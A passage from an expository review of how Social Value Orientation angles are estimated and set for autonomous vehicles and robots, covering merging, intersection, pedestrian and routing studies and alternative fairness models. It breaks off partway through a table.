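An engineer can reply that none of this matters. Schwarting and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both found that the estimate makes predictions more accurate, and merging in the next four seconds doesn't require knowing the other driver's character. On this view, the angle is a convenient summary of how accommodating a driver is being at the moment. It can vary widely, as long as it stays stable long enough to predict the next few seconds.

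This is a good reply for prediction, but it loses some of SVO's appeal. If the angle describes only the present encounter, a car can't reuse it when it meets the same driver at the next junction, and engineers can't apply findings about prosocial people from questionnaire studies. It is also less clear why the number should be a weight on payoffs. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their angle with a number that the network learned without a preset meaning, which might have predicted just as well.

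The interpretation also matters for safety, because a planner uses the angle to predict how people will respond to moves the car has not made yet. Suppose eight of every ten drivers who drop back beside a ramp are making room and the other two are looking at their phones. An estimate of 30° for all ten may predict the next second very well, since all ten gaps are growing. But it also implies that all ten drivers will slow down further if the car moves in, and the two looking at their phones won't.

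A test on recorded traffic can easily miss this error. The recordings show only what happened after the merging driver's actual choice, and that driver may have seen the phone and waited. To find out whether the angle predicts responses, researchers would have to vary what the merging car does while keeping the other driver's situation the same. Connected simulators like the ones in Delft and Leeds allow this control.

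## How to choose the angle of the vehicle or robot itself

Unlike estimating another driver's angle, which is a question of accuracy, choosing the vehicle's own angle means deciding how much weight to give other people's time relative to its passengers'. In the merging example, an autonomous car B with an angle above 18.4° delays its own passengers by 2 seconds to save driver A 6 seconds, whether or not those passengers would have agreed. The patent by Schwarting and colleagues describes three options: a fixed prosocial angle, one that the user enters, and one that changes with the situation. The angle could also depend on how the other road user behaves.

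### Who sets the angle and who pays

The usual fixed choice is 45°, the highest angle at which the vehicle never gives up more than the other driver gains. At 60°, it would give up 1 second to save someone else 0.6 seconds, a net loss of 0.4 seconds. A fixed angle also makes the vehicle easier for other people to predict. But it treats a car taking a passenger to hospital the same as an empty car returning to its depot, even though the empty car has no passenger to delay.

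An angle that changes with the situation could take account of this. The example in the patent is a car that becomes more competitive while merging. But if human drivers look competitive when merging only because the reward function is missing something, the designer should correct that function rather than change the angle. A car at −20° would merge more firmly, but it would also give up 1 unit of its own reward to make another driver lose 3.

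If passengers choose the angle, the people who lose time by yielding have agreed to it. But each passenger does better with a selfish car, whatever the others choose. Suppose that on every trip, each car has one chance to yield, which loses it 2 seconds, and one chance to be yielded to, which saves it 6. If all cars yield, everyone saves 4 seconds. A passenger who switches to 0° saves 6 instead, but if everyone switches, nobody saves any time. A manufacturer could limit this loss by offering only a range of angles, such as 20° to 45°.

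A vehicle can adjust its angle to the other driver in two opposite ways. A reciprocal vehicle is generous to generous drivers and selfish towards selfish ones, which gives people a reason to be considerate. But two vehicles with matching angles may both wait or both go. A complementary vehicle yields to pushy drivers and goes ahead of hesitant ones. This settles who goes first, but its passengers then lose the most time to the least considerate people. Both kinds of vehicle need to estimate the other driver's angle reliably within a few seconds.

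### Swapping places at an intersection

Most early designs used a fixed angle and were tested in simulated traffic. *Intersection Coordination of Mixed Autonomous and Human Vehicles with Heterogeneous Social Preferences* (Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) simulates a central coordinator that gives cars their turns at a four-way intersection. The coordinator starts with the order of arrival, then swaps any two neighbouring cars in the queue if this raises both cars' utilities, which it calculates from their waiting times and angles. For example, if the car ahead is blocking a car that wants to turn left, the next car in the queue may be able to cross immediately.

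The average wait was 5.25 seconds without swaps, 4.94 with every car at 0°, 4.43 with a mixture of angles, and 4.07 with every car at 45°. About a quarter of the total improvement therefore occurred even when cars gave no weight to others' payoffs, because some swaps help one car without delaying the other.

Much of the remaining improvement follows from the rule. At angles up to 45°, a car accepts a delay only if the other car saves at least as much time, so no swap can increase the pair's combined wait. Such swaps were common in the simulation, affecting 20–40% of reservations when some or all of the cars were prosocial, but the simulation does not show whether real drivers would accept them.

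Buckman and colleagues found that cars at 0° gained more than prosocial cars, though not by much. Passengers who could enter their own angle would therefore have a reason to enter 0°. Human-driven cars did worst because they don't transmit where they are going, so the coordinator has to reserve the whole intersection for them and often lets autonomous cars go first. With every car at 45°, swapping increased the delays for human drivers. The coordinator allowed this because the simulation had assigned those drivers an angle of 45° as well, so real drivers could be delayed because of a generosity they hadn't chosen.

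### Making room on the highway

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, chose the angle by experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train groups of autonomous cars at angles from 0° to 90° on a simulated highway where another vehicle had to merge. The angle with the fewest crashes and failed merges, counting both equally, was between the two extremes.

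Merges failed 12.2% of the time when all the autonomous cars were altruistic and 74.4% of the time when only one was. The difference is large partly because the researchers designed the traffic so that a merge needed help from all the autonomous cars. The merging vehicle also could not stop at the end of the ramp, so it crashed into the barrier if it failed to merge.

All the human drivers were simulated, and they generally did not slow down for the merging vehicle, though real drivers sometimes do. If real drivers made room in half of the merges that failed with one altruistic car, the failure rate would fall from 74% to 37%, even if the car were no more altruistic. Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that their driver model was conservative and limited, and that the method needs testing with other kinds of driver.

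The car that opens the gap also slows the traffic behind it. Autonomous and human-driven cars both travelled further on average than when the autonomous cars were selfish, but the drivers directly behind could still have been worse off. The first people to buy altruistic cars might also benefit little from yielding. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021) proves, for a mathematical model of an on-ramp, that such cars reduce total delay only once their share of traffic passes a threshold.

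A car can also be considerate to the driver behind it in ordinary traffic. Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, simulated this with angles from 0° to 45°. Their car weighs keeping its preferred distance from the vehicle ahead against keeping the driver behind close to the speed limit, which they assume is the speed that driver wants. They based the simulated driver on recordings of a person in a driving simulator. With an altruistic car in front, this driver followed at a shorter distance and time gap. They count this as a benefit because it uses the road more efficiently, but it also leaves less time to brake.

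### Merging from a ramp

Poots gave the angle to the merging car rather than to the cars already on the highway. Poots trained the merging car by reinforcement learning, then tested each of three angles on 100 merges in medium traffic.

| Result | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Merges in which someone braked hard | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
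| Merges far from the middle of the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |

The selfish car tended to pull out in front of faster vehicles. The fully altruistic (90°) car often had to brake after merging, and it was the one braking hard in four of its seven conflicts, so its altruism made the ride somewhat worse for its own passengers. The 45° car did best overall, with two conflicts, but 100 merges is a small sample. If 45° and 90° were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six.

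The last row is also odd. The neighbours' side of the reward penalizes the car for being far from the middle of the gap, so the 90° car should have been good at staying near the middle, but it was the worst. Poots reports results for only one trained policy per angle, so the difference could come from that particular training run.

The simulated drivers were fairly easy to deal with. Almost all of them wanted to travel at 26 metres per second, and three-quarters of those in the lane next to the ramp cooperated with the merging car, compared with only half in training. A test with less cooperative drivers might produce a different best angle.

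### Stopping for a pedestrian

In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues trained a car to deal with one simulated pedestrian. They trained separate controllers for angles of 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. At 0° the car sped up to discourage the pedestrian from crossing, while at 80° it slowed early to let the pedestrian start crossing. The average minimum distance between the car and the pedestrian increased with the angle.

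No controller hit the pedestrian in 2,000 test episodes, even though the pedestrian ignored the car in half of them. This is encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670 episodes, which would be unacceptable on a street. The simulated pedestrian's choice of when to cross matched data from two experiments with real people, but the trained car was not tested with real people.

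A designer who sets a high angle still has to check what the car has learned, because the angle alone may not make the car considerate. Crosato and colleagues at first got aggressive driving even at angles close to 90°. Their simulated pedestrian was so cautious that the car rarely received the reward for letting someone cross. They solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of the training.

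The reward function includes the 100-point penalty for hitting the pedestrian in the car's own reward, which is multiplied by cos(φ). The penalty therefore shrinks as the car becomes more altruistic, to about 17 points at 80°. The tests showed no harm from this, but keeping the penalty outside the weighted sum would be safer.

### Tests with real people

Only a test with real people can show how they adapt to the vehicle. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, put people in a driving simulator and found that they accelerated and braked differently depending on whether the autonomous vehicle yielded, refused to yield, or responded to them. The choice of angle can therefore change the behaviour the vehicle has to deal with.

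Giving people enough freedom to react is difficult. In *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving in Mixed Urban Traffic* (2025), participants acted as pedestrians and faced three decision-making algorithms, labelled only by colour. They met each algorithm three times in each of four scenarios. Participants were told roughly what to do, such as to cross first or let the vehicle go. This made the algorithms easier to compare, but it largely settled the order of crossing in advance, so the test could not show whether a considerate vehicle changes who goes first.

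*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* uses an on-screen game that doesn't fix who crosses first. One player controls the speed of a car, and the other controls the speed of a pedestrian whose path crosses the car's. Both lose points for changing speed, the first to cross gets a bonus, and both lose many points if they collide. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people. In the best rounds, the players' angles quickly came to add up to about 90°, while in rounds that ended in a collision, the sum stayed below 90°. The 90° rule in the AI agents' prompt comes from this pattern and is an example of the complementary approach.

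The researchers calculate these angles from the distance each player has covered and their current speed, rather than measuring them separately from the players' driving. When the two angles are added, the distances cancel out, and the sum is 90° exactly when one player is as far above the average speed as the other is below it, after an adjustment for cars being faster than pedestrians. In practice, an agent following this rule slows down when the other player speeds up and speeds up when the other slows down. This is sensible, but it requires no assumption about how much either player cares about the other.

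The researchers then had 24 new participants play against four AI agents, without knowing that their opponents were machines. One agent followed the angle rule and two other rules: make the outcome predictable early, and recognize which side has the advantage. This agent and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as the baseline agent and its partner, and 43% more than two humans. The human partners also scored more with this agent than with any other.

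The live test never tried the angle rule without the other two rules, so the improvement over the baseline can't be attributed to the angle rule alone. Caution also explains much of the improvement, since an agent that simply put avoiding collisions ahead of going first achieved about 85% of it. In a separate test against recorded human moves, adding only the angle rule reduced the estimated risk of collision. That is better evidence for the rule itself, but the recorded players could not respond to the agent.

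### Robots that approach people

A robot that hands out leaflets or gives directions has to approach some people and leave others alone. Sakamoto and Takeuchi (2026), in *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others*, gave a virtual robot a "consideration" setting for this. The robot has its own level of desire for contact and estimates the other person's from how they move. The consideration setting determines how much of the gap between the two levels the robot closes at each step. At a setting of 0.001, the robot takes about 690 steps to close half the gap, and at 0.01 it takes about 70.

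Consideration controls how quickly the robot adapts to the other person's wishes, so it differs from an SVO angle, which sets how much those wishes count. Even a robot with low consideration would eventually leave someone alone if that person kept moving away.

Twenty-three students wearing virtual-reality headsets walked between poles with the robot in the way, and sometimes collected an object from it. They had to turn further away from their path to the pole when the setting was 0.001 (0.29 on a measure of avoidance) than when it was 0.005 (0.22) or 0.01 (0.21). The difference between the two higher settings was not statistically significant, so the benefit of raising the setting may level off quickly.

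A robot that wandered at random scored 0.20, so people may do little to avoid a robot even when it takes no account of them. But when they wanted the object, they had to travel about three times as far to reach the random robot as to reach any of the others. The experiment used real people, but its statistics make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the main analysis treats 54 trials as independent although many came from the same students.

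Sakamoto and Takeuchi did not look for a best setting because they think it depends on the robot's job. They suggest that a guide robot in a hotel or airport should be more considerate than one advertising in a shopping mall. As with a car, the person who chooses the setting may not be the person it inconveniences. A persistent robot may suit the mall's owner, but shoppers have to walk around it.

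### Patents and public roads

MIT has held a patent on the 2019 method since 30 January 2024. The patent's claims cover choosing the vehicle's own score as well as estimating other people's. The Toyota Research Institute supported the MIT team's work, according to TU Delft's *Predicting people's driving personality*. Neither the patent nor the institute's support shows that anyone has used the method in a car.

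Buckman, Toghi, Crosato and Poots did their work in simulators, and none of their papers describes a company using an assigned angle on public roads. Researchers were also still working on the basic method in 2025 and 2026. *Learn2Drive* (2025) describes a lack of systems that combine deep learning with SVO to control a vehicle in real time. *Drive with SVO*, published in an automotive engineering journal in February 2026, addresses how to make autonomous vehicles interact as naturally as human drivers do.

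A company could use a similar weight without publishing it, or under another name. For example, a common model of lane changing has a "politeness factor" that sets how much a driver considers the braking they cause for others. Toghi and colleagues set this factor directly from the SVO angle. Finding out whether vehicles on the road use such a weight would require knowing what their planners optimize.

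## When a more altruistic setting makes things worse

Two considerate cars can each wait for the other. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated this with two cars driving side by side in adjacent lanes. Car 1 has to move into Car 2's lane and prefers to do so ahead of Car 2, but Car 2 would rather keep going than make room. Each car plans with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds. The cars can't communicate, so they may disagree about which one leads, and both give way if each treats the other as the leader or press on if each treats itself as the leader.

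| Car 1 | Car 2 | Average time until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Merges behind | Continues | 4.9 s |
| Merges ahead | Yields | 6.3 s |
| Tries to merge behind | Yields | 10.0 s |
| Tries to merge ahead | Continues | 9.9 s |

Geary and colleagues stopped each run at ten seconds and gave that same score to any run that failed, including crashes. An average of 10.0 therefore means that practically no run succeeded when both cars yielded. The two bad outcomes look equally bad in the table, but a standstill only delays the cars, whereas pressing on can end in a collision. Standstills may also last longer in the simulation than on a road, because the cars replan every 0.4 seconds but never revise their assumption about who leads.

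Whether altruism causes or prevents such a conflict depends on both cars' angles and on how much each has to gain. In the merging example, driver A would save 6 seconds by going first, and driver B would save 2 seconds by going first. If each compares these two outcomes, B prefers to give way at any angle above 18.4°, and A at any angle above 71.6°. Two cars at 45° therefore agree that A should go first, but two at 80° both wait, and two at 10° both try to go first. If both have the same amount to gain, both thresholds are 45°, so two cars at exactly 45° are indifferent and need some other way to decide.

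### Counting the other car's altruism

The ordinary formula counts only the other car's own reward. But if the other car is altruistic too, it also cares about the first car's reward. Geary and colleagues built this into a model they call Augmented Altruism. They use a weight α between 0 and 1 in place of an angle, so that an ordinary altruistic car maximizes (1 − α) · own + α · other, and α = 0.5 corresponds to 45°. In the augmented version, each car counts the other's already altruistic reward:

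R₁ = (1 − α₁) · r₁ + α₁ · R₂

R₂ = (1 − α₂) · r₂ + α₂ · R₁

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for R₁ gives the formula in the paper:

R₁ = [(1 − α₁) · r₁ + α₁(1 − α₂) · r₂] / (1 − α₁α₂)

The weights on r₁ and r₂ still add up to one. The formula is undefined only when both cars have a weight of exactly 1, because each then values only the other's valuation. For two cars with a weight of 0.5, the numerator is 0.5 · r₁ + 0.25 · r₂ and the denominator is 0.75, so each car puts ⅔ on its own reward and ⅓ on the other's, equivalent to an SVO angle of about 27°. Each car acts more selfishly than its weight suggests because the other car's valuation already includes its reward.

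Under Augmented Altruism, the two cars can't both yield. Let A and B be what Car 1 and Car 2 gain by going first. Car 1 yields only if α₁(1 − α₂)B is larger than (1 − α₁)A, and Car 2 yields only if α₂(1 − α₁)A is larger than (1 − α₂)B. Multiplying the two conditions and cancelling common factors gives α₁α₂ > 1, which is impossible because the weights α₁ and α₂ are at most 1.

However, both cars can still press on. Two cars with the same weight and the same amount to gain will always both press on, unless that weight is 1. A manufacturer that gave every car the same weight would therefore need a separate rule for deciding which car goes first.

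Geary and colleagues measure the fraction of the range of possible weights that leads to conflict. When both cars have the same amount to gain, this fraction is 0.5 for SVO and 0.386 for Augmented Altruism. They present this as an improvement, but the two models produce different kinds of conflict. With SVO, both cars yield in a quarter of the range and both press on in another quarter, whereas with Augmented Altruism both press on in the whole 0.386. Augmented Altruism therefore removes the standstills but makes the more dangerous conflict about one and a half times as common. Its advantage over SVO also disappears when one car has more than about three times as much to gain as the other.

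To test the model's assumptions, Geary and colleagues had 11 people use a keyboard to drive a simulated car in more than 1,400 runs. They first asked people to drive either "considerately" or "as if in a rush". Considerate drivers let the autonomous car go first. Drivers in a rush got ahead of a passive car and crashed into an aggressive one. This shows that people can follow either instruction, but it doesn't measure how considerate they normally are. The experiment also could not produce a standstill, because the autonomous car's program reacted only when the participant was ahead.

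The researchers then told the same people that the car had learned from their driving and would now be more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive than they had been, but it ran the same passive program every time. People merged ahead of the car when they believed it was more passive or less aggressive than they were, and behind it when they believed it was more aggressive or less passive.

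Augmented Altruism predicts this pattern. A driver with a weight of 0.6 puts 0.55 on the reward of a partner whose weight is 0.2, but only 0.23 on that of a partner whose weight is 0.8. If both drivers have the same amount to gain, the driver yields to the selfish partner and goes ahead of the altruistic one. Geary and colleagues conclude that people take the other driver's altruism into account and that SVO cannot explain this. But a purely selfish driver would also merge ahead of a car that seemed likely to make room. Schwarting and colleagues' planner would allow for this too, because it uses the other driver's SVO angle to predict their behavior. The experiment shows that beliefs about the other driver matter, but it doesn't show that people calculate anything like the augmented reward.

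### Angles that add up to 90°

With ordinary SVO, the two cars' thresholds are arctan(A/B) and arctan(B/A), which add up to 90° however much each car has to gain. If the cars' own angles also add up to 90°, one car is above its threshold and yields while the other is below and pushes ahead, unless both are exactly at their thresholds. If the angles add up to more than 90°, both cars may wait, and if they add up to less, both may push ahead. The best setting therefore depends on the other driver. A car set to 70° works well with a driver at 20°, but two cars at 70° can end up waiting for each other.

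*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* found a similar pattern in the best rounds of its on-screen game between a pedestrian and a car. Its formula for a player's angle is

angle = arctan(r_other / r_self)

r_self = exp(k · d/t) · exp(k · v − v_mean)

r_other = exp(k′ · d′/t)

d is the distance the player has covered, t is the time so far, v is the player's current speed, and v_mean is the average speed in the data. The factor k is 1 for the car and 2 for the slower pedestrian, and k′ and d′ are the other player's values of k and d.

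Suppose both players have covered the same distance after this adjustment. A player moving at the average speed has an angle of 45°. A car going 1 metre per second faster than average has an angle of 20°, and a pedestrian walking half a metre per second slower than average has an angle of 70°, so the two angles add up to 90°. If both players are faster than average by these amounts, the sum falls to 40°, and if both are slower, it rises to 140°.

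In those rounds, one player kept a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In middling rounds, both accelerated before one gave way, so the sum dipped below 90° and then recovered. In poor rounds without a crash, both sped up and then slowed down, and the sum swung back and forth. The sum is therefore useful for spotting trouble early, even though its formula uses only speeds and distances.

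The most successful AI agent in that work combined the angle rule with two others, including one for recognizing which player has the advantage. When each agent played against a copy of itself, those without the advantage rule scored consistently lower. Under the angle rule alone, if two identical agents both speed up, both then slow down, and once both have slowed, both speed up again. The advantage rule breaks this symmetry by giving priority to the player who is closer or faster.

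The advantage rule also makes the car somewhat more assertive than the pedestrian, because the car loses 100 points in a collision and the pedestrian loses 150. This helps the players coordinate in the game, but on a street the pedestrian, who is easier to injure, would give way. A designer who wants pedestrians to have priority could make the car less assertive than the pedestrian instead.

### When there is no best action

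A high angle can also leave a planner with no best action at all. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, studied this in quadratic games, where each agent's cost depends on the squares and products of the two agents' actions. The agents minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, but the weights are still cos(φ) and sin(φ). An agent's problem has a single best solution only if

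cos(φ) · A + sin(φ) · D > 0

where A is the curvature of the agent's own cost as its action changes, and D is the curvature of the other agent's cost as that same action changes. Positive curvature gives a bowl with a lowest point. Negative curvature gives a hill, where the cost keeps falling the further the agent goes.

Suppose A is 1 and D is −0.5, as when an agent that moves aside by x metres incurs a cost of x²/2 and lowers the other agent's cost by x + x²/4. The condition then requires tan(φ) to be less than 2, so the angle must be below about 63°. Below that limit, the best distance to move is tan(φ) / (1 − tan(φ)/2), which is 0.8 metres at 30°, 2 metres at 45°, 13 metres at 60° and more than 100 metres at 63°. Above the limit, moving further is always better, so the problem has no solution.

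The problem can start at a lower angle when both agents respond to each other. Suppose that when both move aside, each agent's cost falls by xy/4, where y is how far the other agent moves. Each agent's best distance then increases with the other's. If both have the same angle φ, each moves a distance of tan(φ) / (0.75 · (1 − tan(φ))) at equilibrium.

| Angle of both agents | Best distance if the other stays still | Equilibrium distance for each |
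|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.8 m | 1.8 m |
| 40° | 1.4 m | 7.0 m |
| 44° | 1.9 m | 38 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | none |
| 50° | 2.9 m | −8.3 m |

At 45°, each agent still has a best response to any action by the other, but no pair of actions are best responses to each other. At 50° an equilibrium exists again, but both agents move in the opposite direction. A designer who looked at only one agent at a time would miss this.

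Calderone and Oishi found the same behaviour in a simulation of two agents whose paths cross. Each agent is penalised for effort, for leaving its intended path and for being close to the other agent. The agents' individual problems are well posed up to 67.5°, but when both agents have the same angle, the equilibrium grows without bound near two values, which work out to about 38° and 57°. The paths were close to those of selfish agents at 22.5° and became erratic near those two values. The usual prosocial setting of 45° lies between them, so a small error in the penalties could matter.

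A real car would not drive off to infinity, because its acceleration and steering are limited and it has to stay on the road. The simulation has no such limits, and its penalty for closeness keeps shrinking as the agents move apart, even when they are already far apart. A planner with realistic limits would find a finite plan, but that plan might use all the available braking or steering to help the other car only a little. Designers can reduce this risk by making the benefit of extra distance level off. They can also check the condition above, but it ensures only that each agent has a best response, not that the equilibrium stays within reasonable bounds.

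### Delays across a road network

Altruistic vehicles can also choose routes that reduce other people's delays. In the network models below, a fully altruistic vehicle minimizes total delay, including its own, so it corresponds to 45° in the utility formula, not 90°. If every vehicle did this, total delay would be as low as possible. But *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) notes that having only some altruistic vehicles can make congestion worse than having none.

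Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, work out when each outcome occurs. In their model, human drivers choose the route with the shortest travel time. Altruistic vehicles choose the route with the smallest sum of t + f · t′ over its roads, where t is the travel time on a road, f is the traffic on it, and f · t′ is the total delay that one more vehicle causes the others on that road.

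Altruistic vehicles make no difference if every route takes equally long when the roads are empty. Yi and Wei assume that the travel time on each road is k · fⁿ + b, where f is the traffic on the road, b is the time on an empty road, and n is the same everywhere. An altruistic vehicle instead weighs each road by (n + 1) · k · fⁿ + b. If all routes have the same total b, altruistic and selfish vehicles rank the routes identically, and the total traffic on each road stays the same.

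Altruistic vehicles never increase total delay if every route passes through the same junctions in the same order, with a choice only between parallel roads from one junction to the next. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) had earlier given a bound on total delay for similar networks, where each player chooses a single road and delay rises linearly with traffic. If a share α of the players is altruistic, total delay is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α) times the lowest possible. This bound falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruistic, and to 1 when all are.

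Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018), in *Altruistic Autonomy*, reported an even larger benefit, a fourfold reduction in average travel time in their traffic simulations. But they measured this reduction from the worst equilibrium that selfish drivers could reach. Their theory shows that the best selfish equilibrium can be far better than the worst, so altruism may account for only part of the reduction.

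Altruistic vehicles can increase total delay when routes share some roads but not others. Yi and Wei show this with a modified Braess network, a standard example in which adding a road can slow everyone down. Selfish drivers in this network avoid a direct road that takes 18.3 time units even when empty, because the other routes take about 13.9. An altruistic vehicle takes the direct road because doing so would reduce total delay if everyone else kept to their routes. But human drivers switch routes to fill the space it leaves, which cancels the benefit, and total delay rises because the altruistic vehicle still has a longer trip.

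Total delay rises until about 5% of vehicles are autonomous, but solving the equations for this network gives an increase of less than 0.1%. The example proves that altruism can increase total delay, but not that it would do much harm on real roads.

In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) calculates the greatest harm that partial altruism can cause in networks made by joining roads in series and in parallel. This worst-case harm is largest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, shrinks to nothing as the share approaches 0 or 1, and is greater when delays rise more steeply with traffic. It also exceeds the worst-case inefficiency of entirely selfish traffic. These limits cover all networks of this type, so they don't predict what would happen in a typical city, but they suggest that the transition period, when many cars are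 altruistic and many are not, needs the most care.

Central control alone would not prevent the harm. Yi and Wei prove that, if travel times are convex (each extra vehicle adds at least as much delay as the last), a controller that routes the whole autonomous fleet reaches the same equilibrium as separate altruistic vehicles. Like the separate vehicles, this controller treats the human drivers' routes as fixed. A controller that anticipated the human drivers' reactions could at least avoid making things worse, because it could always send its vehicles where selfish drivers would have gone.

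*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* gives the controller this ability. It models a short stretch of highway where vehicles join and leave, and through traffic in the outer lane can stay there or move to the inner lane. Too many selfish drivers move over. The controller tells altruistic cars to stay, but for each one that does, a selfish driver who would have stayed moves over.

In the paper's main example, total delay therefore doesn't change until about 60% of these through vehicles are altruistic. It then falls, reaching its minimum at about 70%. In a version with several SVO angles among both human and autonomous vehicles, the improvement starts at about 75% and comes in steps. In this model, a city that went from 10% to 50% altruistic cars would see no benefit, and its planners might wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

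The best level of altruism also depends on how accurately a planner can measure delays. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* calculates the level that gives the lowest worst-case delay when those measurements are uncertain.

### Do people take advantage of cars that yield?

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* attributes the flat stretch below 60% to selfish drivers exploiting the altruistic cars. In the model, however, both lanes are exactly as slow there as before, so the selfish drivers gain nothing. They start to gain only above 60%, when all of them are in the faster inner lane and the altruistic cars are in the slower outer one. The model assumes that human drivers are selfish, so it cannot show whether real people would behave this way.

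The experiment by Geary and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because people merged ahead of a car they believed to be passive. But it had only 11 participants, who each made four merges in this part and were told to change lanes as early as possible. Going ahead of a car that is likely to make room may also be good coordination, since someone has to go first. It becomes exploitation when the person goes first even though the other side loses more than the person gains. The experiment did not vary how much each side had to gain, so it can't distinguish coordination from exploitation.

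In the game between pedestrians and cars, one AI agent put avoiding collisions ahead of going first, and it scored lower than its human partners. The reported score differences imply that the partners averaged about 60 points and the agent about 47, while people playing each other averaged about 42. The humans did not know they were facing a machine, so they could not deliberately exploit its programming. People who could recognize a cautious car on the street, and who met such cars every day, might insist on going first more often.

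A lower angle would not fully protect a car from such people, because any car that prioritizes avoiding collisions has to brake when someone forces their way in, even if its angle is 0°. Drivers and pedestrians who learn that autonomous cars reliably brake can exploit both selfish and altruistic ones.

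## Motives that a single weight cannot express

Two people with different motives can both score about 37° on the Slider Measure's six main items. One may be inequality-averse and want the two payoffs to be close, while the other is a joint-gain maximizer who wants the largest total, however unequal it is. The utility formula describes only the joint-gain maximizer, because at 45° it adds the two payoffs regardless of who gets them.

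### Equality or the largest total

The nine optional items of the Slider Measure separate these two motives. Each item is a line of possible payoffs that includes a point where both people get the same amount. Item 12 runs from 50/100 to 100/90 (own payoff first). An inequality-averse person picks the point where both get about 91.7. A joint-gain maximizer picks 100/90, because the total is highest there, at 190 compared with 150 at the other end.

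A selfish person would also pick 100/90 on item 12, so distinguishing selfishness from joint-gain maximization also requires the mirror-image item 15, which runs from 90/100 to 100/50. On item 15, the joint-gain maximizer gives up 10 so that the other person gets 50 more, while the selfish person takes the 100. The inequality-averse person again picks about 91.7 each.

No single angle produces both of the inequality-averse person's answers. Under the utility formula, choosing a point partway along the line requires an angle of about 79° on item 12, which is almost altruistic, and about 11° on item 15, which is almost selfish.

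Murphy and colleagues turned the answers into an index from 0 (always the most equal split) to 1 (always the largest total). Of the 79 people who had answered prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to equality and 45% closer to joint gain, with one person exactly in the middle. The most common result, at 29%, was to maximize joint gain every time. The paper also gives a median of 0.571, which is impossible if 54% of people were below 0.5. So it is uncertain which group was larger, but neither motive was rare.

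The difference between maximizing joint gain and avoiding inequality can matter at a ramp. Suppose driver B has already lost 8 seconds letting other cars in when driver A arrives. Yielding again would delay B by another 2 seconds and save A 6. A joint-gain maximizer in B's position yields, because this saves 4 seconds in total. But yielding would leave B with 10 seconds lost and A with none, while holding position would leave them with 8 and 6, so an inequality-averse driver holds position. A planner that sets φ to 45° would predict that both types of driver yield.

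To make that comparison, a planner needs each driver's losses so far. The utility formula uses only the changes a manoeuvre causes, but inequality depends on totals, which have to be counted from some starting point. In a laboratory both people start with nothing, but on a road B could start counting at this ramp, at the beginning of the traffic jam or at the beginning of the trip.

People also disagree about what a fair share is. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews a 2007 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which pairs of people invested money, earned a high or low rate of return by chance, and then divided the total. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of participants believed in equal shares, 38.1% in shares proportional to their investments, and 18.4% in each person keeping what their investment had earned, including the effect of luck. In a later study with other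 students, only 22.5% favoured equal shares. Similarly, a driver who has queued for ten minutes may feel entitled to go before one who has just driven past the queue, even if the second driver has more to gain.

### One angle when ahead, another when behind

Economists usually model these motives by letting the weight on the other person depend on who has more. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known version in 1999:

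U = own − a · max(other − own, 0) − b · max(own − other, 0)

The parameter a measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and b how much they dislike being ahead. A person with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 gives away half of $100 in a Dictator Game, because each dollar given narrows the gap by $2, which is worth $1.20 to them. The same person rejects an offer of $20 out of $100 in an Ultimatum Game, because accepting is worth 20 − 0.5 · 60 = −10, while rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0.

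An even split in the first game requires an SVO angle of 45°, and the rejection in the second requires an angle below −14°, so no single angle explains both choices. Fehr and Charness object more generally that SVO treats a person as either kind or envious, so it cannot explain why the same people pay to help in some situations and pay to harm in others.

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), use a more general function:

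U = (1 − w) · own + w · other

The weight w equals ρ when the person is ahead and σ when they are behind, and it falls by θ if the other person has behaved badly. Each value of w corresponds to an SVO angle whose tangent is w/(1 − w), so the model gives a person one angle when ahead and another when behind. When θ is zero, the model reduces to ordinary SVO if ρ and σ are equal, and to the Fehr–Schmidt function, with ρ = b and σ = −a, if ρ is positive and σ is negative.

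Two of their games show why the distinction is useful. In both, a student could give up 100 units so that another student gained 400. In one game, this changed the payoffs from 700/200 to 600/600 (own payoff first), and 73% of students did it. In the other, it changed them from 600/300 to 500/700, leaving the chooser behind, and only 33% did it. The utility formula gives the same threshold for both choices, a social value orientation angle of 14°. The first game was played in Berkeley and the second in Barcelona, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

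Charness and Rabin then fitted several models to 903 choices from their two-player games. A model's log-likelihood measures how probable people's choices are under that model, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Model | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind | Log-likelihood |
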